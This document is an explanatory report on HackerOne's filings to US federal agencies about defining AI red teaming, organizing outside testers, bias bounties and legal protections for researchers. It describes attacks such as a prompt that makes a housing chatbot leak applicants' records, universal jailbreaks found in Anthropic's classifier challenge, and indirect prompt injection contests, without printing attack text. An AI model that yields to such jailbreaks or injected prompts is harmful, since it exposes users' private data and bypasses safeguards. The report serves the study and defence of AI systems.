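# HackerOne's comments on US federal AI policy and the definition of AI red teaming

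## What the 2023 federal documents and HackerOne meant by AI red teaming

AI red teaming is structured testing that tries to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or misbehave. The term entered US federal policy in 2023, first in promises the White House obtained from leading AI companies and then in an executive order by President Biden. HackerOne is a San Francisco company through which businesses and government agencies pay outside hackers to find flaws in their systems. Since December 2023, it has filed comments with federal agencies on what AI red teaming should cover and how outsiders should take part. The term's scope has been in dispute throughout. It comes from computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker, and the 2023 documents extended it to failures that can occur without an attacker, such as discriminatory answers.

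HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a filing with the White House science office, lists the company's outside testing services as bug bounties, vulnerability disclosure, penetration testing, AI red teaming and code security. It names Amazon, Anthropic, General Motors and the Department of Defense among the customers. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid security flaw they report. A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws, with no promise of payment. In a penetration test, hired testers attack an agreed target for an agreed time. HackerOne's AI red teaming can take more than one of these forms. Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*, on a 2024 company survey, mentions penetration tests, security assessments and bug bounties. When HackerOne urges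 an agency to require AI red teaming, it is promoting a service it sells. Its arguments may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to check them against the views of people who don't sell such services.

Several of HackerOne's filings answer a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a federal agency asks the public for views before it writes guidance. Anyone may reply, and the agency doesn't have to follow the advice.

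### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments. A notice from the American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

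In the first commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They agreed to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, what happens when a model can use tools or control physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The document does not define red teaming, and it applies the term to testing for risks as different as weapons, hacking and discrimination.

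The fourth commitment concerned third parties finding weaknesses that may remain even after robust red teaming. The companies promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses such as "unsafe behaviors." But a company could instead keep the promise by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. Such programs ordinarily pay for security flaws, so a company could add a chatbot and still pay nobody for reporting a biased answer.

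Both promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which on a literal reading excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The privacy group EPIC also pointed out, in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to their promises.

The fourth commitment comes close to describing HackerOne's business, but the company's *Public Policy* page lists no filing on the commitments. No HackerOne blog post or press statement about them from July to September 2023 has been found either. The first US filing on AI listed on the page is dated 21 December 2023.

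### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 3(d) of the official text, published in the Federal Register (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The work "often" takes place under controlled conditions, with AI developers taking part. Dedicated red teams "most often" do this testing, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviors, limitations, and risks from misuse.

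The definition's opening words contain its only requirements, that the testing be structured and that it look for flaws. The words "often" and "most often" make the rest a description of usual practice, and "such as" leaves the list of flaws open. An engineer who looks for flaws by working through a planned set of polite questions about rental housing is therefore doing AI red teaming, even if nobody plays the attacker. Someone who comes across a bad answer by chance probably isn't, because they weren't doing structured testing.

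HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) ends its quotation of the definition with "unforeseen or undesirable systems". This misquotes "system behaviors" and omits limitations and misuse, so it is better to quote the official text.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, 270 days to produce guidelines for developers' red-teaming tests. It also required companies building "dual-use foundation models", roughly the large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, to report their red-team results to the government. Until NIST's guidance existed, those reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list was much narrower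 than the order's definition of red teaming, which also covered discriminatory output.

The earliest traceable HackerOne statement on federal AI policy came a day after President Biden signed the executive order. Michiel Prins, a co-founder, told The CyberWire's *Red-teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023) that the endorsement of red teaming showed the administration recognizing what ethical hackers could contribute. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra wrote that discussion of independent and external research was "glaringly missing". They noted that the order did call for recommendations to agencies on external testing. Those recommendations do not establish a role for researchers who test without an invitation, so on this point the text supports Geiger and Chopra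 more than Prins.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, marks it as defunct. A later order set up voluntary government testing of models within 30 days of their public release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

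### NIST's questions and HackerOne's answer

NIST began its share of the work by publishing a request for information on 21 December 2023, with replies due by 2 February 2024. NIST (2023) asked where red teaming helps most, what it can and cannot find, and which other practices should fill the gaps. It also asked how to order and document an exercise, whom to put on the team, what the exercise would cost a small organization, and whether to test a model, a whole system or a particular deployment. Another question was how the design should differ between risks such as chemical weapons and discriminatory output.

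None of the listed questions covered what should count as red teaming, and terminology came up only in a later part on international standards. NIST classed red teaming as a form of model validation and verification in one list, and in another as a way of gathering human feedback, alongside randomized trials and A/B tests (which compare two versions of a product on live users). Validating a model and gathering feedback are quite different tasks with different measures of success.

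NIST received nearly 250 submissions. HackerOne's, dated 2 February 2024, went to the gap. In HackerOne's *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024) the company argued that the order and NIST were using "AI red teaming" as a generic name for several techniques of finding and assessing risk. It asked NIST for a high-level technical guide that would describe each major kind of test under four heads:

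- the purpose of the test
- the general method
- the outcomes it seeks
- the metrics for judging performance

HackerOne said such a guide would help organizations see where each test fits in their wider risk management, stop people from confusing one test with another, and set a baseline for a sound testing program. The filing mentions in-house testing, penetration testing, bug bounties and bias bounties (bounties for finding unfair behavior in an algorithm) as topics for the guide, but HackerOne did not draft the descriptions.

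With its request, HackerOne warned that red teaming must not replace other safeguards, including vulnerability management, which is the routine of tracking, ranking and fixing known flaws. HackerOne did not argue the point at length, but the reasoning is easy to infer. A red-team exercise samples a system's behavior for a few weeks, and its findings are of little use to an organization with no routine for fixing flaws.

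Organizations with different interests from HackerOne's asked for similar clarity. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, told NIST that red teaming "is not even a single technique" in AI. It distinguished classic attacks on vulnerabilities, hostile prompts meant to draw out unwanted behavior, and exploration of what a system can do. In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also asked NIST to define and distinguish the types of red teaming. This support makes HackerOne's recommendation hard to dismiss as salesmanship. However, HackerOne did not follow its own advice very strictly. Its filing also offers NIST the company's playbook for "AI red teaming engagements", which includes a public bias bounty as an example.

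### Where HackerOne drew the line between security and other harms

A guide that separates tests needs a boundary between kinds of failure, and HackerOne has drawn that boundary in more than one place.

In December 2023, HackerOne wrote to the Copyright Office about legal exemptions for researchers. It counted research on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI data (the traditional triad of computer security) as security research, along with research on the safety of AI systems and their users. Its example of a non-security issue was racial discrimination in housing or financial decisions.

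Two months later, in February 2024, HackerOne still paired safety with security, and proposed separate reporting channels for "harms unrelated to security and safety". The filing does not make clear what counts as safety. It lists safety, harmful output and bias as three issues, but its example of testing for "bias and other non-security risks" is an instruction to generate a harmful image. A violent image could therefore reasonably be classed as a safety issue or as one of the others.

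In its April 2024 letter to the Justice Department, *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, HackerOne used a simpler division between security and everything else, and no longer treated safety as a separate category. (The CFAA is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.) HackerOne called everything outside security "non-security harms" and gave bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation as examples.

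HackerOne gave a full definition in June 2025, in response to a Defense Department inquiry about using AI to help decide whether software is secure enough to run. HackerOne's *Software Fast Track (SWFT) Automation & Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes AI red teaming as "a structured, adversarial testing process" for uncovering flaws that could lead to misuse, failure or harmful unintended consequences. The testing can evaluate "functional vulnerabilities", such as whether an attacker can exploit a security flaw, and "systemic risks", such as how the model might generate harmful outputs. Biden's order described red teaming as "most often" adversarial, while HackerOne made "adversarial" part of its opening description, although its next sentence says that red teaming "typically" takes an adversarial approach.

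The word "bias" does not occur in that filing. HackerOne also dropped it from a sentence about its own services that it reuses from one comment to the next. In February 2024, the company wrote that it conducted "algorithmic bias reviews" to reduce "biases and undesirable outputs". By June 2025, it wrote of "algorithmic reviews" to reduce "unintended outputs". The version in HackerOne's *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the company helps reduce "undesirable outputs" and does not mention the reviews.

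The audience alone does not explain this. The Defense Department had asked about software approval, not fairness, but bias was also less prominent in HackerOne's October 2025 filing, which repeated its April 2024 request about the anti-hacking law. The earlier letter listed bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. The new one listed "unintended outcomes, toxic content, and other non-security harms", and mentioned bias only in a reference to what the Justice Department had supported in 2024. The presidency had changed hands between the two filings. HackerOne has not publicly explained the wording, so a political motive is only an inference, though a fairly natural one.

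The substitution also changes the meaning. "Unintended output" includes arithmetic errors and invented citations, which "bias" does not. It can also exclude some biased output, because if a landlord's screening tool marks down applicants from certain neighborhoods under a rule its developer chose, the result may be discriminatory but intended.

### Two complaints about the same term

Within the security community, Geiger and Chopra had objected to the order's definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy article calls AI red teaming under the order "an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests", arguably including penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning, and cautions against conflating them. The article came from the organization behind the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works for better legal and business conditions for security research. In its reply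 to NIST, the council said that testing should be only one part of a program that also includes risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the council stressed the distinction between security and non-security testing.

The council kept this position in 2026, when it commented on a draft NIST profile and asked for a clear separation between cybersecurity risks and broader concerns such as bias or hallucinations (confident false statements by a model). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary, the council argued that people identify, validate, mitigate and disclose the two in different ways. This is a good practical argument, because an engineer can reproduce a data leak and patch it, whereas a pattern of unfair answers may take hundreds of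 comparisons to establish and may require retraining the model to fix. However, HackerOne is a founding member of the council, and its February 2024 warning about red teaming closely follows Geiger and Chopra's wording, so the agreement between HackerOne and the council is not independent confirmation.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had the opposite concern, that red teaming had become too narrow. It was responding to a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models by typing prompts. Such testing does not cover theft of the model, poisoned training data, or any AI system that does not take written instructions. CSET also warned regulators that if they equate red teaming with AI testing and never settle on a definition, any requirement will be "wide open for interpretation".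 It described red teaming as a single phase in a longer process of looking for failures.

In the same year, Geiger and Chopra thought the term had broadened, while CSET thought it had narrowed. Both were right about what they examined, which was the text of an order for Geiger and Chopra and a contest for CSET. They differ on the remedy. CSET wanted a shared definition that covers both safety and security, and in its reply to NIST, CSET (2024) recommended testing the model, the surrounding system, the user's interaction with it and the live deployment. The council cares more about keeping the two kinds of risk separate. A federal guide could satisfy both by using one umbrella term and describing the tests under it separately, which is roughly what HackerOne had proposed.

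### The definition NIST uses now

In 2026, NIST's online glossary still has an entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, but it contains only the first sentence of the Biden order's definition, which describes a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. It omits the second sentence, which covers harmful or discriminatory outputs. NIST took the entry from its Special Publication 800-218A, a guide to secure software development for generative AI that the order had commissioned. The guide dates from July 2024, six months before the order was revoked, so the change of president does not explain the shorter text.

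The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the term differently. In *AI Red Teaming*, it describes red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems", a subset of software testing and evaluation. This definition excludes testing by a developer's own staff, although the companies had promised internal red teaming in July 2023 and NIST's definition allows it. NIST may yet add detail in the cybersecurity profile on which HackerOne and the council commented in early 2026. It was still reviewing those comments in November 2026, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which now says "Super Intelligence" where it used to say AI.

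### Two failures, sorted by each definition

Suppose a city's housing office runs a chatbot with access to applicants' files. In the first failure, an attacker writes a prompt that makes the chatbot disclose another applicant's income records. In the second, a user with no ill intent asks where to look for an apartment, and the chatbot steers them away from certain neighborhoods because of their ethnic-sounding surname.

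| Wording | Leaked records | Discriminatory advice |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 (if the model is in scope) | Red teaming covers it as misuse; an ordinary bug bounty would probably pay for it | Red teaming covers it as a societal risk; a bounty pays only if the company extends it past security |
| Federal Register, Executive Order 14110 | A vulnerability open to misuse | A flaw that the definition names |
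| HackerOne, December 2023 | Security (confidentiality) | Non-security |
| HackerOne, February 2024 | Security | Unrelated to security and safety; separate reporting channel |
| HackerOne, April 2024 | Security | Non-security harm |
| HackerOne, June 2025 | Functional vulnerability | Systemic risk |
| Center for Cybersecurity Policy, for the council, 2026 | Cybersecurity risk | Broader trustworthiness concern |
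| CSET, February 2024 | Security failure of the wider system | Societal risk; affected communities should join the test |
| NIST glossary | A flaw or vulnerability | A flaw, if the reader chooses to count it |
| CISA | Covered if a third party tests | Covered if a third party tests and discrimination counts as safety |

Every definition covers the leak, and apart from CISA's condition about who does the testing, they differ only in what they call it. For the discriminatory advice, the wording of the definition determines whether a tester has to look for it, which office receives the report, and possibly whether the law protects the person who found it.

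The two failures also require different tests. A single transcript can prove the leak, but to show the steering, a tester has to ask the same question many times, changing only the surname, and compare the answers. A team hired to think like attackers may never try that. A vendor whose contract uses NIST's glossary definition could test for leaks, skip the surname comparison, and truthfully report that it had red-teamed the chatbot. An agency that wants the surname comparison has to name discriminatory output in the requirement.

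## How to run a test with outside testers and handle their findings

In its February 2024 filing, HackerOne gave NIST a procedure for running a test with outside testers. It was based on a 2023 company blog post, *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins. HackerOne presented the advice as lessons from its work for technology firms and cited no trials comparing testing methods. The filing differs from the playbook in a few places that matter to anyone copying the advice into a contract.

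### Scope and objectives

HackerOne told NIST that AI red teamers "cannot approach a model blindly", though testers of ordinary software sometimes start with no inside knowledge, as a real attacker would. The red teamers need to know the system's purpose, where it will run, its safety features and its limitations. Without that context, they can't tell a failure from a correct answer. Advice on drug doses, for example, is proper from a hospital tool but alarming from a shopping assistant. *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, HackerOne's current guide for customers, adds that testers should get architecture diagrams, a list of what is out of scope and, where possible, a separate copy of the system to attack.

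The weakness of these tests is that the customer decides what testers can examine. For example, if a housing office lets testers talk to its chatbot but disconnects it from the applicant files, the office won't learn whether the chatbot leaks those files.

The filing added a step on objectives, which the playbook lacked. HackerOne's example of a vague objective is "Generate image of [harmful subject matter]". Its better version also lists details that the image must include. With a vague objective, testers can submit reports that meet the wording without showing the harm the customer had in mind. For the housing chatbot, "Get it to recommend different neighborhoods to two applicants whose messages differ only in surname" is easier for a tester to attempt and a reviewer to check than the vague "make it discriminate".

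Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such wording in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow each one, for a total of 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named either a broad area, such as physical harm, or one specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Fewer attacks succeeded when the instructions defined the harm. These results support choosing precise objectives over moderately precise ones, but not over broad ones, and human testers may respond differently. Precise objectives can also lead testers to miss other harms because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. An organizer can reduce that risk by leaving some time for open exploration.

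HackerOne doesn't always meet its own standard. The current guide's sample target for a safety test, with a suggested payment of $250, is any image containing blood, which would include a picture of a nosebleed.

### Testers and time

The playbook recommended 15 to 25 testers. In the filing, HackerOne instead asked for "a sufficient number", depending on the length and scope of the work, and did not explain the change. A flexible number suits national guidance because a clinic's appointment bot and a frontier model need teams of different sizes, but it gives a contracting officer no specific number to put in a contract.

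HackerOne also wants testers with varied backgrounds, experience and skills, because different people try different things. Recruiting from a community of hackers may not achieve this, since the people a housing chatbot steers away from a neighborhood are unlikely to have accounts on a bug bounty platform. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open method. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enroll in a NIST pilot in the fall of 2024, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers then chose the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to combine wide recruitment with skill, but the paper describes the design more than the results, so it does not establish that a broader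 crowd finds more problems.

HackerOne told NIST that engagements of 15 to 60 days had worked best because the technology changes so quickly. The playbook said HackerOne had run tests with no end date in "at least a handful of cases". By February 2024 the company was saying that open-ended testing could be the most effective option for fast-changing systems. Its current product runs for 15 or 30 days, with about a week of planning before and a week of reporting after.

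A short test can end before a skilled tester finds a way in, but during a long one the developer may change the model and be left with findings about an old version. HackerOne's current guide advises customers to change the model as little as possible during a test. This is hard in continuous testing, so each report should at least record the model version.

### Format, pay and care for testers

HackerOne runs most of these tests in private because safety issues are sensitive. A small invited group is also easier to manage. Anthropic (2025), for example, kept a bounty program invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. A public program reaches more people, but anyone can flood it with reports. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private programs after a wave of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026).

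HackerOne recommends paying testers a fixed fee for taking part plus a reward for each specified result. It calls this mix the most effective without naming the alternatives it tried. The logic is plausible, because the fee pays for hours spent on failed attacks, which are also informative, and the rewards give testers a reason to keep going. But rewards also encourage testers to pursue whatever is quick to find and easy to count, and to keep promising ideas to themselves, although HackerOne says collaboration matters more here than in ordinary security testing.

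The size of the rewards also affects what testers look for. HackerOne's current guide suggests at least $3,000 to $5,000 for a critical report, and $7,000 to $10,000 when the system is hard to test or others have already tested it thoroughly. Its sample severity table covers problems such as account takeovers and leaked documents but has no row for biased or toxic output. Safety failures instead earn a fixed sum per target, so a tester with little time would do better looking for leaks than for bias.

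Testers may have to read or produce disturbing material, so HackerOne asks that they be adults, give explicit consent, receive regular mental health support and be encouraged to take breaks. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Suh (2025) compares the work to content moderation and lists among its risks secondary trauma, the psychological harm that can come from repeated exposure to such material. Paying by result discourages breaks, because bounty programs generally pay only the first person to report a flaw and a tester who takes an afternoon off may lose money. A contract should specify who provides and funds the mental health support, since HackerOne's filing doesn't.

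### Where a finding goes

Under coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a flaw privately to the responsible party, and the two agree on when to make it public. HackerOne asked NIST to recommend the same process for non-security flaws, but through a separate channel, because assessing them takes different skills. In the housing example, a security engineer can handle the leaked income records, but judging the steering by surname takes someone who knows fair-housing law.

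Separate channels can fail when a report lands in the wrong one. Twitter (2021) warned entrants in its bias contest that it would close any bias report sent to its security program as "Not Applicable". OpenAI (2026) handled this better when it opened a safety bounty beside its security bounty in March 2026. Staff from both programs sort the reports and can pass them across. But the safety bounty is narrow. It pays for problems such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, and excludes most cases in which a model only breaks content rules. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. The steering would meet the first condition, but probably not the second if fixing it requires retraining.

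HackerOne staff co-wrote a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with academics and other specialists. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, summarize its proposals as standard flaw reports, clear rules of engagement, legal safe harbor for testers and a central hub that would collect and analyze flaws from many developers. The case for a hub is that one flaw can affect several companies' systems. Independent evidence for this comes from CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some attacks devised against one model also worked on others, especially when the first model was harder to break. A tester who tells only one developer may therefore leave the others exposed. But the hub would hold working attacks on unfixed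 systems, so it would need tight control over access.

The filing also encourages organizations to publish statistics on the flaws they find and fix, which the playbook had not encouraged. Comparing these statistics requires a common scale. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that none exists for the severity of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety rules. Judges also disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all, which *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) identifies as a threat to comparisons between red-team results.

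### Bias bounties and the Twitter contest

HackerOne, which wanted bias bounties included in federal guidance, told NIST that AI operators were increasingly using them. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) found only five programs in a November 2024 search. US organizations ran all five as time-limited contests, with total prizes ranging from $7,000 to $24,000. The English-language web search could have missed private programs, but five in about three years is slow growth.

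HackerOne's example was the contest it hosted for Twitter in the summer of 2021. Twitter gave entrants the model and code it used to crop photos for previews, and one week to find harms its own researchers had missed. Four judges scored the entries on the type of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and other criteria. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, said writing the scoring rules was the hardest part, because earlier research had rarely itemized harms and assigned each a value. Five entries shared the $7,000 in prize money. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winner showed that the cropping favored slim, young faces with light or warm skin, and the next two entries showed bias against people with white or grey hair and a preference for English over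 Arabic script.

Twitter had already found racial and gender bias in the model, so the results on age and script are good evidence that outsiders can find kinds of unfairness that a company's own staff missed. But this was an easy system to open up. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, noted that Twitter had already published the model's flaws and partly retired it. The group also objected that awarding more points for harms that affect more people discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Kucenko and colleagues report no further public bias bounty from Twitter. An agency that buys access to a commercial chatbot usually can't give testers the chatbot's code. Entrants in the Defense Department's 2024 bias bounty had to test a language model without special access.

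### What the counts can prove

The playbook's main evidence for crowdsourced red teaming is a single engagement in which 18 testers made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and over 100 in two weeks. After the first day, the rate fell to roughly 6 findings a day. It would be reassuring if the testers had used up the easy flaws, but they may instead have worked fewer hours, and HackerOne did not publish the hours.

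The playbook doesn't report how severe the findings were or how many were variants of the same flaw. A hundred valid findings could all be ways around one weak filter. The playbook also doesn't report how much of the system the team covered, and no in-house team or automated tool tested the same system for comparison. The figures show that a small group of outside testers found flaws quickly in one unnamed product.

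*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) is an example of fuller reporting. It describes a public contest on the Gray Swan platform with 464 participants, 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 (about 13%) were successful attacks on 13 models. The organizers removed duplicates before counting, but their method catches only exact copies.

Anthropic also published more detail about two tests that it ran with HackerOne's support. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty program in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a prototype filter. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless questions, which makes a test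 of this kind easier to pass.

Anthropic's public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody passed all eight levels, and then four entrants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An organizer who had stopped after five days would have reported that nobody passed. The cash prizes Anthropic announced on 5 February, two days after the start, may also have contributed to the later successes. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total and the others nothing, which is about $15 for each hour spent by all participants. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same participation and payout figures but leaves out the five days without a success.

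Anthropic ran another program with HackerOne in May 2025, offering up to $25,000. When it announced the end of that program and the start of a successor, it did not report any results.

### Crowds and automated testing

HackerOne's figures don't compare what a human crowd finds with what software finds, and research on the question is divided. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But more than half of the automated cases also included manual work, and people who write scripts may be more skilled or persistent. The result favors people with tools over people without them, but it is weak evidence about tools working alone. The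 researchers' company, Dreadnode, sells automated tools, so its commercial interest is opposite to HackerOne's.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes the opposite, that people consistently outperform automated methods in tests of leading models, especially when defenses adapt or the system is complex. In a hacking contest covered in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams of AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 all-human teams. The challenges were general security puzzles, though, and people supervised the agents.

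HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, conceded in an interview that AI is good at finding familiar types of bugs at scale and that routine findings will earn researchers less (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Sprague thinks people still have an advantage in finding flaws that depend on how an organization works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse, but wouldn't predict how long that will last. About six weeks earlier, in *AI floods security teams with findings*, Sprague (2026) had said people's advantage lay in what happens after a flaw is found.

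People still need to check what automated tools report. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), an automated judge flagged 312 possible failures, and human reviewers confirmed 19. At that rate, an agency's staff would read about 16 reports for each real flaw. An agency could run an automated tool first, have people verify its results, and then pay outside testers only for flaws the tool missed. That would save money on routine findings and show what the outside testers add.

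## Legal protection for independent testers

Testers in a company's bounty program have permission to attack its system, but a researcher who tests it uninvited could face legal action under two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It is a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works (Federal Register, 2024). Copyright covers computer programs, so someone who breaks through a chatbot's login could violate both laws.

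HackerOne wants a safe harbor from these laws for people who test AI systems. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow stated conditions.

### What the 2022 charging policy protects

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy, section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors, applies to researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must also take care to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of the type of product or service tested, or of its users.

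Safety appears only in the condition on how the researcher uses the results. HackerOne identified a gap here, because the researcher must still be looking for a security flaw. A chatbot that offers Black customers worse loans may not have one, since nobody has broken in and no data has leaked.

Another part of the policy, which HackerOne's filings don't mention, makes the gap much narrower. Prosecutors may not bring a CFAA case against someone merely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. One of the policy's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, which is a common way to test for discrimination. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must show that code or configuration, not just a contract, barred the person from the part of the computer they entered. Typing questions into a public chatbot doesn't ordinarily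 bypass such a barrier.

This protection has limits. The owner can withdraw permission by sending a clear cease-and-desist letter, after which the department treats the researcher as unauthorized. The policy is internal guidance and gives defendants no enforceable rights. It does not affect civil suits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. State prosecutors may also bring similar cases that federal prosecutors would decline, a risk the Hacking Policy Council raised in 2023, according to disclose.io's *Advocacy and Activism*.

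### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from Section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the law will probably hinder lawful uses during the next three years. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI models.

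HackerOne supported the petition in December 2023 and asked the Copyright Office to extend it to discrimination and other harmful outputs. It also asked the Office to clarify how the existing security exemption applies to AI. As evidence that legal uncertainty deters research, HackerOne cited its own experience and *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers who planned to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. The case is mixed evidence because the researchers feared prosecution, but a federal judge concluded in 2020 that merely breaking the websites' terms would not violate the CFAA.

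In its March 2024 reply comment, HackerOne raised the problem of AI systems that run on another company's platform. A model's developer might welcome bias testing through a bounty when the business that deploys it does not. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation on the petitions, HackerOne gave no evidence on this point.

The petition had some support in government. On 15 April 2024, John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section, sent the Copyright Office a letter stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. HackerOne described the letter as support for the exemption, and Law360's *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says* called it "some support". In May, Senator Mark Warner wrote that researchers should be able to show how malfunctions and misuse may cause physical or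 psychological harm. *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, by HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, quotes him.

### The objections from rights holders and developers

The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app developers; DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a group of copyright owners called Joint Creators II.

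The two licensing bodies objected that the exemption was far too broad. They feared that, because manufacturers now put AI in televisions and disc players, permission to study AI would become permission to break copy protection. The Hacking Policy Council replied that the exemption covered a particular class of works and a specific set of users. The Register agreed that the wording was too broad, so she considered only generative AI that companies offer as an online service. The worry about disc players does not apply to that narrower class.

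Opponents also complained that nobody had identified which technical locks researchers needed to bypass. The council and a group of academic researchers responded by listing account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and safeguards against harmful output. Joint Creators II made the more damaging argument that the real obstacle was contracts. Its representative told a hearing that the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". The academics had acknowledged that the risk of losing an account may deter researchers by itself, though they said the legal threat made matters worse. The Register cited their acknowledgment when she rejected the petition.

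ACT and Joint Creators II also thought it was too early to write rules for such a new technology through a copyright proceeding. The Register suggested that Congress might act, but invited researchers to apply again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering them.

### What the Copyright Office decided in October 2024

The Librarian did not grant the exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the Librarian adopted the Register's recommendations in full. The Register called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. She recommended denial because Section 1201 probably does not prohibit the methods researchers described, so an exemption would not help them. She went through the methods in turn:

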